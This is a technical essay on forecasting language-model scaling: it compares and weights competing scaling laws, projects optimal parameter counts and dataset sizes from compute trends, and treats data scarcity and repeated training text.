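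The three-term law is good at the job Schaipp designed it for. It closely matches an earlier law for the best batch size, using only 28% of the training runs. But its fitted irreducible loss is about zero, which can't be right for text, and a second dataset gave quite different values for E, A and α. Schaipp warns that the law isn't the most reliable tool for dividing compute between model size and training data. A forecaster could reasonably give it a lot of weight on batch size and very little on model size.

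### Fixed exponents as a prior

Theory might help where the fits disagree. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models and that only the coefficients depend on the data and architecture. Their argument has three parts:

- Error from too little training falls as the cube root of training time. They trace this to softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, because the training signal weakens as predictions become more confident.
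- Error from limited width (the number of values in the model's internal representation of each token) falls in proportion to 1/width. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, and the features interfere with one another.
- Error from limited depth falls in proportion to 1/depth, because the layers do similar work and partly average out each other's errors.

The number of parameters, N, is about 12 × width² × depth, so for a well-shaped model the width and depth errors together fall as N^(−1/3). If data grows in step with training time, α and β are both 1/3. The best model size then grows as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

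This is a position paper, and Liu and Gore say that their hypothesis needs more testing. Its formulas fit the reconstructed Chinchilla data and two other families of models well. The 2024 refit is also compatible with it, since its α is within one standard error of 1/3 and its β within two. But Zhao and Ren derive a data exponent that depends on how rare the useful features in the data are and how much each one contributes to the loss. If they are right, new data can change the exponent. The molecular models with α = 0.017 are also hard to reconcile with a universal law, though molecular data is very different from ordinary text.

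This is a reason for a forecaster to start from a = 0.50 and to ask for good evidence before moving far from it. Suppose the starting estimate has a standard error of 0.05, and a new paper reports 0.60 with the same standard error (these numbers are invented). Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives 0.55. If the new paper reported a believable standard error of 0.02, the result would be 0.59.

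Liu and Gore tested their exponents on the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, so a forecaster who starts from the theory and then updates on the refit partly counts the same evidence twice. Fixed exponents also wouldn't determine the best number of tokens per parameter. In Liu and Gore's formula, that number is the cube of the ratio between two fitted coefficients, so overestimating the ratio by 26% doubles the result.

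### Comparing laws on held-out runs

The most useful evidence about a law is how well it predicts runs larger than those used to fit it. A forecaster with access to the data can fit each law to the runs that used less compute and compare its predictions with the results of the rest, as Videau and colleagues did with 112 high-compute runs. The comparison needs to use the same runs, text and method of counting parameters for both laws. Otherwise, a difference in setup could be mistaken for a difference between the laws.

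*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) holds out roughly the 10% of runs that used the most compute and reports a win rate for each pair of formulas. To get the win rate, it resamples the remaining runs 200 times, refits both formulas each time, and counts how often each one predicts the held-out runs better. If the new law wins 150 times out of 200, a forecaster could give it a weight of 75%. But a law that wins by a tiny margin every time would get a weight of 100%, so it helps to look at the size of the errors too.

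*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) treats the error on held-out runs as a guide to the accuracy of a law's recommendations. That seems fair for predictions of loss, but less so for the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, because loss changes little near the optimum. The held-out runs should therefore include some with too many or too few tokens for the model's size. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) makes a similar point about the runs used to fit the law.

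A forecaster can also check whether two fitting methods agree on the same data. Czech and colleagues found that, on Meta's Llama 3 runs, the parabola method and the full formula gave almost the same allocation once they removed curves that were off-centre or too flat. A new law that depends on such curves deserves less weight.

A more formal approach is to average over many possible curves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a small transformer on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some of which change slope or rise for a while. Given the first few points of a real curve, the model returns a probability distribution for the rest. On 72 image-classification curves, its average error was about 0.028 in log terms, against 0.041 for the best single formula. The gain on language tasks was smaller (0.019 against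 0.022), and on machine translation, where the curves are simple, some single formulas did better.

Lee and colleagues also score each method by the log-likelihood, which is high only if the method gave a high probability to what happened. This penalises overconfident intervals as well as inaccurate predictions. Their method handles one resource at a time, so forecasters can't use it to work out the split between model size and data. It also generally assumes that a curve that is still falling will continue on its current trend, because an unexpected change of slope is too hard to predict. Its intervals therefore don't cover the possibility that scaling slows down later.

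### Turning errors into weights

A forecaster can turn held-out errors into weights with a version of Bayes' rule:

odds for the new law = prior odds × exp[λn(r_old² − r_new²)/(2s²)]

Here r_old and r_new are the typical (root-mean-square) errors of the two laws on the held-out runs, s is the error expected from a good law, and n is the number of independent tests. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, discounts the result for the distance of the extrapolation. At λ = 0, the forecaster keeps the prior odds.

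As an invented example, suppose that on 20 held-out runs the old law is typically off by 1.2% and the new one by 0.8%, and that s is 1%. With n = 20 and no discount, the odds for the new law are about 3,000 to 1, which is far too high for such a small improvement. The runs share their data, tokenizer and training code, so they amount to far fewer than 20 independent tests. Discounting to n = 4 lowers the odds to about 5 to 1.

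Suppose the fitted runs go up to 10^20 FLOP, the held-out runs go up to 10^23, and the forecast is for 10^26. The test covers three of the six orders of magnitude between the fitted runs and the forecast, so λ might be 0.5. The odds are then 2.2 to 1, or about 70% for the new law and 30% for the old one. No theory supports this choice of λ, but some discount is clearly needed. Real tests often cover a much shorter range. Porian and colleagues checked their law at about three times their largest fitted budget, and the spiking-network study tested its law at ten times its largest fitted budget.

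The prior odds should reflect differences in data and architecture. If the new law comes from small models of an unusual design and the forecast is about large transformers, the odds in favor of the new law might start at 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 1. The same test would then give the new law a weight of about 43%. A forecaster should probably also reserve some weight, perhaps 10%, for the possibility that both laws are wrong, and use a much wider range of outcomes for that case.

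The strength of the evidence depends a lot on the question. In the replication, the refit's log-likelihood was 42 higher than that of DeepMind's unrounded coefficients, which is overwhelming evidence for the refit coefficients over DeepMind's in the same formula. It is much weaker evidence that the formula will still hold at 10^26 FLOP.

### Sampling the coefficients together

The weights account for uncertainty about which law to use, but each law's coefficients are uncertain too. Zhao and Ren note that an error in the exponent has more effect the further the forecast is from the fitted runs. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ) and γ is off by 0.01, extrapolating over four orders of magnitude in C changes the predicted reducible loss by about 10%.

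Drawing each coefficient separately from its own range would be a mistake. In the 2024 refit, β has a standard error of 0.02. Raising β alone by that much cuts the data penalty at 16.4 trillion tokens by 46%. But a fit with a higher β would also need a higher B to match DeepMind's runs. Keeping the penalty the same at 50 billion tokens, the middle of DeepMind's range on a log scale, requires raising B by 64%, and the penalty at 16.4 trillion tokens then falls by only 11%. This trade-off could account for nearly all of B's standard error, which is 62% of its value.

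Bootstrapping keeps these relationships intact, because each refit produces a complete set of coefficients. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), for example, uses 1,500 refits both for error bars and to show which coefficients move together. With bootstrap samples for each law, a forecaster can combine everything as follows:

1. Pick a law at random, in proportion to the weights.
2. Pick one complete set of coefficients from that law's refits.
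3. Calculate the best N and D for the chosen budget, and the loss.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and read off the averages and ranges.

If a paper doesn't include its refits, the forecaster may be able to recover the run data from a figure, as Besiroglu and colleagues did, and bootstrap it.

### An example with two laws

In this example, the old law is the 2024 refit and the budget is 10^26 FLOP. The new law's results and both weights are invented.

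| | Old law | New law (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (invented) | 30% | 70% |
| Best model size | 1.02 trillion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Best dataset | 16.4 trillion tokens | 41.7 trillion tokens |
| Predicted loss (nats) | 1.880 | 1.850 |

The weighted average loss is 1.859. Taking weighted averages of the other two rows is less sensible, because the resulting 586 billion parameters and 34 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 20% more than the budget. Averaging the logarithms avoids this and gives 530 billion parameters and 31.5 trillion tokens. But that model isn't optimal under either law, so it is usually better to keep the two possibilities separate.

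The spread of the forecast comes from the uncertainty within each law and the disagreement between them:

total variance = average variance within the laws + w(1 − w) × (difference between the laws)²

where w is the weight on the new law. Suppose each law on its own has a standard error of 0.03 nats for loss. Combining them raises this only to 0.033, so for loss it hardly matters that there are two laws. For model size, suppose that one standard error is a factor of 1.6 under each law, which is about what the refit's range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter implies. The combined figure is a factor of 1.9.

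The difference is easier to see with a specific question, such as whether the best model at this budget has more than 700 billion parameters. If the uncertainty in model size follows a bell curve on a log scale, a forecaster who had switched entirely to the new law would put the probability at about 12%, while one who kept 30% of the weight on the old law would put it at about 32%.

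## Projecting model size and training data forward in time

A scaling law of the Chinchilla type gives the best model size and amount of training data for a given compute budget, so a forecast of compute can be converted into a forecast of both. Training compute has grown by a roughly constant factor each year, which means its logarithm has followed a roughly straight line. If that trend continues, the logarithms of the best model size and amount of data will also follow roughly straight lines.

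### The algorithm

Let V be log₁₀(N × D). Because C = 6ND, V is also log₁₀(C/6), and the formulas for the optimum become straight lines in V:

log N* = log G + [β/(α+β)]·V

log D* = −log G + [α/(α+β)]·V

The projection then takes four steps.

1. Collect models with known dates, sizes and datasets, and fit V = v + gT, where T is time in years and g is the growth in orders of magnitude per year.
2. Put this line into the two formulas. Log N* now grows at g·β/(α+β) per year and log D* at g·α/(α+β).
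3. Fit the historical trends of log N and log D from the same models.
4. Use the historical trends up to the date when developers adopt the new law, and the lines from step 2 after that.

The two slopes in step 2 add up to g because a new law changes only how compute is divided between model size and data. If compute grows fivefold a year (g = 0.7) and the law splits that growth evenly, model size and data each grow about 2.2-fold a year. Under the Kaplan exponents, model size would grow 3.2-fold and data 1.5-fold.

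The switch in step 4 causes a one-time jump in projected model size and training data, because the old trend and the new optimum rarely give the same values on the adoption date. If projected model size falls by some factor, projected training data must rise by the same factor, or the projection has accidentally changed the amount of compute. This is an easy way to check the arithmetic.

### Nardo's 45 models

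Nardo carried out this projection in September 2022, during a six-hour paid work trial with Epoch AI, and meant the method to work for any later law too. The data came from a public database of machine learning models. It listed 73 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022, of which 45 had figures for both size and data. With T counted in years from 1 January 2018, ordinary least-squares regression gave:

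V = 0.834T + 18.40

log N = 0.479T + 8.67

log D = 0.356T + 9.88

Compute therefore grew about 6.8-fold a year. Using this growth rate, Nardo asked how model size and training data would have grown under two scenarios, one where every developer followed the Kaplan law exactly and one where every developer followed the Chinchilla law exactly. The table gives Nardo's lines as printed, with the growth rates they imply.

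| History | log N | log D | Yearly growth in size | Yearly growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the 45 models | 0.479T + 8.67 | 0.356T + 9.88 | 3.0× | 2.3× |
| Everyone follows Kaplan | 0.609T + 8.48 | 0.225T + 10.1 | 4.1× | 1.7× |
| Everyone follows Chinchilla | 0.384T + 8.59 | 0.450T + 9.813 | 2.4× | 2.8× |

On a log scale, developers put 57% of their extra compute into larger models. The optimal share is 73% under the Kaplan law and 46% under the Chinchilla law.

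Nardo found it surprising that models had not followed Kaplan more closely. This seems less surprising because the Kaplan law only came out in 2020, two years into the period, so a single line through all 45 models averages the behaviour before and after it. The sample also mixes the largest models with much smaller ones. The fitted line gives 51 billion parameters for April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion.

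The largest models followed the Kaplan law more closely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts GPT-3 at about 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM at 1.44, and concludes that practice at the time was close to the Kaplan law. That slightly overstates how close PaLM was. For PaLM's compute, Nardo's version of the Kaplan formula gives a model with 1.5 trillion parameters and 0.18 tokens per parameter. On a log scale, PaLM's size was about 60% of the way from the Chinchilla optimum to the Kaplan one.

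For the forecast itself, Nardo kept the historical lines until April 2022 and used the Chinchilla lines from then on.

### Checking the arithmetic

If all three least-squares regressions use the same 45 models, the lines for log N and log D must add up to the line for V. The slopes add up, apart from rounding (0.479 + 0.356 = 0.835), but the intercepts add up to 18.55, while Nardo's line for V has an intercept of 18.40.

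The results use two different values for the base-10 logarithm of compute. The Kaplan line for model size uses 18.55 (0.73 × 18.55 − 5.06 = 8.48), and the Chinchilla line uses 18.40 (0.46 × 18.40 + 0.123 = 8.59). The two histories were supposed to have identical compute, but the Kaplan one has about 1.4 times as much.

The difference shows up clearly at the switch. In April 2022, T is 4.25, and the lines give these values:

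| Line | Model size | Data | Change in size | Change in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 51 billion | 247 billion | – | – |
| Chinchilla, intercept 18.40 | 17 billion | 532 billion | ÷ 3.0 | × 2.2 |
| Chinchilla, intercept 18.55 | 19 billion | 643 billion | ÷ 2.6 | × 2.6 |

With the printed intercept, switching to the Chinchilla law would lower projected training compute by 29%, though a new scaling law should not change it. With an intercept of 18.55, predicted model size falls 2.6-fold and predicted training data rises 2.6-fold, so projected compute stays the same.

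The corrected Chinchilla lines start at 8.66 for log N and 9.89 for log D, almost exactly where the historical trends start. So the typical language model of early 2018 had about the right split between model size and training data under the Chinchilla law, presumably by luck, and models drifted away from that split over the next four years. If developers had switched to the Chinchilla split in April 2020, the jump would have been only about 1.7-fold.

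Nardo's formula also has a rounding problem like the one described in section 2. It combines the exponent 0.46, which comes from DeepMind's unrounded coefficients, with a value of G calculated from rounded ones (and with A misprinted as 403.4, which hardly matters). As a result, it gives 50 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 40 billion.

### Words and tokens

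The Chinchilla law takes D in tokens, but the database probably records it in words. Nardo enters PaLM's dataset as 585 billion, while the technology news site Synced (2022) reported 780 billion tokens. The first figure is exactly three quarters of the second, and 0.75 words per token is the usual conversion for English. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which documents a later version of the database, says that the training data of language models was measured in words.

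If every entry has this problem, log D and V are both too low by 0.125. Correcting this changes the levels but not the slopes. The historical trend for April 2022 becomes 51 billion parameters and 330 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla optimum becomes 22 billion parameters and 750 billion tokens. The jump shrinks from 2.6-fold to 2.3-fold.

The choice of coefficients matters about as much as the units. With the same correction for words, DeepMind's unrounded coefficients give a 2.8-fold jump, and the 2024 refit gives only a 1.7-fold jump. A forecaster in 2022 did not have the refit and would have been too confident in any of these figures.

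The guide also counts each data point only once, so N × D understates the compute for models that trained on the same text several times. Where a developer has published the training compute C, it is safer to fit V to log₁₀(C/6).

Even the amount of text in a token varies between tokenizers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's new tokenizer fits an average of 3.94 characters of English into each token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same English text takes about 20% fewer tokens. This difference is small compared with a 2.3-fold jump, but it is about a quarter of a year's growth in data at Nardo's historical rate.

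### How the projection did

The table below compares the projection, after correcting its intercept and units, to six of the larger dense models in Epoch AI's list of tokens per parameter. "Size from compute" is the model size that Nardo's Chinchilla formula gives for the developer's actual compute, taken as 6ND.

| Model | Released | Actual size | Projected size | Size from compute | Actual tokens | Projected tokens |
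|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 49 billion | 48 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 69 billion | 59 billion | 2.0 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 78 billion | 118 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | 154 billion | 243 billion | 9.0 trillion | 7.4 trillion |
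| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 169 billion | 340 billion | 15.6 trillion | 8.2 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 195 billion | 165 billion | 18 trillion | 9.7 trillion |

The projection is within a factor of two for every dataset. Without the switch, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of two for the LLaMA-65B dataset and by a factor of seven for the last two. All six models are also smaller than the historical trend predicted, so the switch moved the forecast in the right direction for both model size and training data.

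For the sizes of the three largest models, though, the old trend was closer. It predicted about 650 billion parameters for July 2024, 1.6 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, while the projection with the switch was too low by a factor of 2.4. The old trend was closer because it had two errors that offset each other. It put too much compute into model size, but it also implied much less compute than these developers had, since it was fitted to models of all sizes. The projection with the switch had only the second error.

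This is a good reason to score forecasts of compute separately from forecasts of how it is split between parameters and data. Given the actual compute, the Chinchilla formula comes within a factor of about 1.5 for the first five models. It misses Qwen2.5-72B by more than a factor of two, because that model was trained on about 250 tokens per parameter, far more than any of the Chinchilla estimates.

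Switching instantly to the new optimum in April 2022 was too early. In Epoch AI's list, BLOOM-176B (July 2022) has 2.2 tokens per parameter and GLM-130B (August 2022) has 3.1, much like the models of 2021. Large training runs take months to prepare and carry out, and LLaMA-65B, with 22 tokens per parameter, did not appear until early 2023. A projection could instead blend the two lines, shifting weight from the old trend to the new optimum over about a year. Epoch AI's 2024 projection of dataset sizes similarly mixed the historical trend with a path that assumed compute-optimal training.

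The projected ratio of tokens to parameters also grows too slowly, at only about 17% a year under Nardo's Chinchilla lines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in models with downloadable weights, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Much of this growth is related to the cost of serving models to users, which the next section discusses.

Part of it also comes from a change in what "model size" means. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, so its 15.5 trillion training tokens come to 15.5 per parameter or 484 per active parameter. For these models, training compute depends on the active parameters (C is about 6 × N_active × D), and a law fitted to dense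 models doesn't determine how large the full model should be. A forecast of model size for 2027 therefore has to specify whether it counts total or active parameters.

### Llama 3.1 405B and Meta's own law

Llama 3.1 405B is the most informative of the six models because Meta's paper explains how the company chose the model's size. Meta fitted its own scaling law rather than using DeepMind's, and extrapolated it to 3,800 times the largest compute budget in the fit. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Training at that size would take 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 5% over the stated budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The final model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

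Meta used 4.5 times as much compute as Nardo's corrected trend line gives for July 2024. To exclude this error, the next table uses Meta's actual compute and shows how it would be split between model size and training data under each law.

| Law | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, Nardo's version | 11 trillion | 0.57 trillion | 0.05 |
| Chinchilla, Nardo's version | 340 billion | 18.6 trillion | 55 |
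| Chinchilla, unrounded coefficients | 273 billion | 23 trillion | 85 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 618 billion | 10.2 trillion | 17 |
| Meta's actual choice | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

Nardo's version comes closest, within 16% of the right size, but this is partly luck because the rounding problem raised its model size. Without that problem, it would have missed by a third. The refit misses by half, even though it describes DeepMind's runs better than the original coefficients do. All the Chinchilla versions are far closer than Kaplan, which is off by a factor of 27.

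It isn't clear why Meta's law gives more than twice as many tokens per parameter as the refit. The data were different, with Meta's final mix made up of about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. But most of the difference may come from the 60% excess in tokens that Czech and colleagues found in Meta's parabola fits. Dividing Meta's 16.55 trillion tokens by 1.6 gives about 10.3 trillion, almost the same as the refit's figure. This is only one comparison, so the match could be a coincidence.

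Meta may have trained a somewhat smaller model than it should have, because it trusted a slightly biased law. A forecast of model size therefore has to predict what developers will believe the optimum is, with the best estimate of the true optimum only as a guide. Large developers now fit private laws on private data, so they may learn little from a newly published one. Meta's data exponent of 0.53 or 0.54 is about the same as the 0.54 in DeepMind's parametric fit, so using Meta's law would change the level of the projection but hardly its growth.

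### Whether a new law changes compute growth

These projections assume that V keeps growing at the same rate after the new scaling law is published. That rate could change, because a better split between model size and training data lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Developers could respond by spending less, or by spending more because each dollar now buys a better model.

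In an essay prompted by the efficiency of DeepSeek's models, Epoch AI argues that cheaper progress is likely to raise spending. Its main reason is what it calls the performance effect, in which an improvement that still works at the largest scale makes the largest runs more worthwhile. A better split between model size and data fits this description well, whereas distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) mostly lets more developers reach a level that others had already reached. The second reason is that businesses can substitute AI for other things they pay for, especially human labour, so a lower price could increase AI's share of total spending.

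The essay's evidence is that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance has fallen about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. This shows that efficiency gains needn't reduce spending. It is weaker evidence that they increase spending, which might have risen for other reasons, and we can't observe what would have happened without the gains.

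The essay also gives the strongest argument against its own view. Computing became vastly cheaper throughout the second half of the twentieth century, and its share of US GDP rose to about 1% by 2000. The share then fell even though computers kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted one already had one. If AI reaches a similar point, a more efficient scaling law would mostly save money.

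Suppose a new law makes compute m times as effective, and demand for effective compute rises by a factor of m^ε when its price falls by a factor of m. Developers then buy m^(ε−1) times as much physical compute. With invented values of m = 3 and ε = 1.5, they buy 1.7 times as much, and with ε = 0.5 they buy 0.58 times as much. In both cases V shifts by 0.24, which is about four months of growth at fivefold a year. A single law would need a much larger effect, or a lasting effect on the growth rate, to change a projection over several years by much.

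Growth in training compute shows no clear break around the adoption of the Chinchilla law, though this is a rough test. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and 4.4-fold a year from February 2022, just before the law came out. But the 90% interval for the later period is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, so a substantial speed-up or slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

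Supply also limits how quickly developers can increase compute in response to a new law. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A developer can move chips from other work or rent more, but the world's total supply for the next year or two is largely settled. It seems reasonable to leave g unchanged at first and widen its range for later years.

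### The projection with current compute growth

According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Nardo's figure of 6.8-fold is above that range, but it covers a different group of models over a shorter period.

The growth rate roughly agrees with the growth in developers' spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which together imply 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in total compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At the same rate of hardware improvement, their total compute would grow roughly 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year. These totals include compute for serving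 users and running experiments, so they are only a loose check on the growth of training compute.

The new slope, g = 0.7, describes frontier models, so the projection needs a frontier starting point instead of Nardo's line, which describes the average notable model. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table starts there and multiplies compute by five each year. Each cell gives parameters, then tokens, for a dense model that uses the whole budget for pretraining.

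| Law | Mid-2025 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Mid-2027 (1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP) | Mid-2028 (6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, unrounded coefficients | 0.9 trillion; 94 trillion | 3.8 trillion; 540 trillion | 8.0 trillion; 1,300 trillion |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 2.3 trillion; 36 trillion | 12 trillion; 170 trillion | 28 trillion; 380 trillion |
| Meta's law, exponent 0.537 | 1.3 trillion; 66 trillion | 5.6 trillion; 370 trillion | 12 trillion; 880 trillion |

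Under all three laws, model size grows by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3 a year and training data by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4. Under the refit, the reducible loss falls by about 25% a year. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates the usable stock of public text at about 400 trillion tokens. The token counts projected for 2028 are close to or above that, so developers couldn't follow these projections for long without repeating data or finding more.

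The projection's starting point is uncertain. A run on this trend would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's compute, but Epoch AI lists no such run. Developers may have stopped disclosing their compute, or growth may have slowed. Epoch AI's totals also include training after pretraining, which these scaling laws don't cover. If half of the compute went to reinforcement learning, the predicted model size and training data would each be about 1.4 times smaller, which would delay the projection by about five months.

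Growth in training compute could also slow. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers have grown faster by taking a larger share of the supply, but Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of it, their growth will depend on total production. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year from mid-2025, the frontier run of mid-2028 would use 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the refit, that run would have 9.5 trillion parameters and 137 trillion tokens, each about a third of the figure in the table.

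Within Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold annual growth, compute in mid-2028 varies by a factor of 3.4. Because that compute is split between model size and training data, each varies by a factor of only about 1.8. The choice between the unrounded Chinchilla coefficients and the refit changes each by a factor of 3.4. Better coefficients would therefore improve three-year forecasts of parameter counts or dataset sizes more than a better estimate of compute growth would, unless growth slows sharply.

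## Data limits, serving costs and what developers actually train

The earlier projections assume that training text is free and unlimited and that training is a developer's only expense. But text is scarce, which gives developers a reason to train larger models on fewer tokens. They also pay to run models for users, and smaller models trained on more tokens reduce that expense. Serving costs have had the stronger effect so far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that recent open models were trained on about 20 times as much data per active parameter as the Chinchilla ratio implies.

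### Adding a cost of data to the budget

Nardo proposed replacing the compute budget with a financial one that covers both training and data collection:

6ND + K(D) = C

Here K(D) is the cost of collecting D tokens, expressed as the compute that the same money would buy. Minimising the loss under this budget changes the condition for the optimum to

αA/N^α = r · βB/D^β, with r = 6N / (6N + K′(D))

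K′(D) is the cost of obtaining one more token, and 6N is the compute needed to train on it. If text is free, r is 1 and the condition is the same as in section 2. If every token costs as much to obtain as to train on, r is 1/2. Under the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law, the best model for the same total budget is then 1.85 times larger than if text were free, and is trained on 27% as many tokens.

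Whether this matters depends on the price of text. Nardo estimates that PaLM cost about $12 million to train, or about $15 per million tokens. Text much cheaper than that hardly changes the best split. But developers also pay lawyers, consultants and other specialists to write examples and grading guides. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year from this work. Such data probably costs far more per token to obtain than to train on.

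### A hard ceiling on text

A hard ceiling is the extreme case, in which text is free up to some limit and unavailable at any price beyond it. Nardo set the limit at 3.2 trillion tokens, a blogger's estimate of all publicly available text. On the old trend, datasets would reach it in May 2025. If developers followed the Chinchilla law, they would reach it in December 2023. (With the corrections to Nardo's intercept and units from section 4, the dates become January 2025 and August 2023.)

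Once the text runs out, all growth in compute goes into model size, so parameter counts grow 6.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. A law that calls for more data can therefore lead to faster growth in model size after that point.

Falcon-180B passed this ceiling in September 2023, and Llama 4 Scout used about 40 trillion tokens in April 2025. The method was sound, but the estimate of the data stock was far too low.

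Developers can also use synthetic text to increase D when human text is limited. *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open models and their training data, classes more than half of Phi-4's 10 trillion tokens as synthetic, including web pages rewritten by a model. For Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens are synthetic.

Current estimates of the stock of usable public text are about 100 times Nardo's ceiling. The 2024 summary of *Will we run out of data?* gives about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper's own figure of 400 trillion, used in section 4, is within that range. The study projects that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

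The limit on available data also rises, though slowly. In 2024, Epoch AI's director told Semafor that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while training datasets were growing by 200% (*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*).

Under the refit, the optimal dataset size for the largest training run is 36 trillion tokens in mid-2025 and grows 2.2-fold a year. If the stock of text was 300 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and grows by 7% a year, the optimal dataset size reaches the stock in mid-2028. Growth in the stock delays that date by only about four months. Using the ends of the 90% interval for the stock gives early 2027 or spring 2030. DeepMind's unrounded coefficients, which call for much more data, give early 2027 with the central estimate of the stock.

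Reaching the ceiling on training text would hardly affect the loss at first, because loss changes little near the best split of compute between model size and data. With fivefold annual growth in compute and no new text, the reducible loss under the refit falls by 22% in the first year, 16% in the second and 11% in the third. Without the ceiling, it would fall by 25% every year.

A larger model can make up for only so much missing text. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that, with the Chinchilla coefficients, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss. The exact reduction is 8.5-fold with the published coefficients and 7-fold with the refit.

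### Training on the same text more than once

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text more than once. Each full pass is an epoch, so U unique tokens repeated for e epochs give D = eU training tokens. In the Chinchilla law, a repeated token counts as much as a new one, an assumption that becomes less accurate as e grows.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the 2023 study that first fitted a widely used law for repetition, replaces D with a smaller "effective" dataset:

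D′ = U · [1 + 15 · (1 − exp(−(e − 1)/15))]

Training for four epochs on the same text is as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 epochs are as useful as about 10.5 times as much. However often the text is repeated, the benefit never exceeds that of 16 times as much new text. In the study's largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

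The law discounts surplus parameters in a similar way, but more steeply, so it favours smaller models trained for more epochs. The study tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The model sized using its law had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla choice and reached a lower loss.

This formula can't describe runs in which repetition does harm. However many epochs a model trains for, its predicted loss never rises. In real runs it does, because the model starts to memorise its training text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* instead keeps the full value of D and adds a penalty for repetition:

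L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P · (e − 1) · N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. On models with up to 1 billion parameters, P was about 0.023. Across the runs with more than one epoch, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. A version with four fitted constants did better still, and the researchers used it to choose a model for each test budget. They then trained the models that all three laws recommended. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better):

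| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 law | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| 2026 law | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The 2026 paper attributes the opposite advice to the 2023 law's baseline, the fit to DeepMind's data points described in section 2. That baseline explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's own single-epoch runs. Refitting it to those runs raised the figure to 99% and reversed the advice.

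This explanation is convincing, but the smaller model still performed better in the 2023 test, which used about 300 times as much compute as the largest test in the 2026 paper. Forecasters should probably treat it as an open question whether to adjust model size up or down at frontier scale.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain another part of the disagreement. They compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text and found that the extra loss depends almost entirely on (e − 1) · N/U, raised to the power 1.07. This is nearly the same penalty, from separate experiments. If the amount of unique text is fixed, larger models tolerate less repetition, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one, but if the text grows along with the model, the best number hardly changes. Earlier studies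 reported different trends because they held different things fixed.

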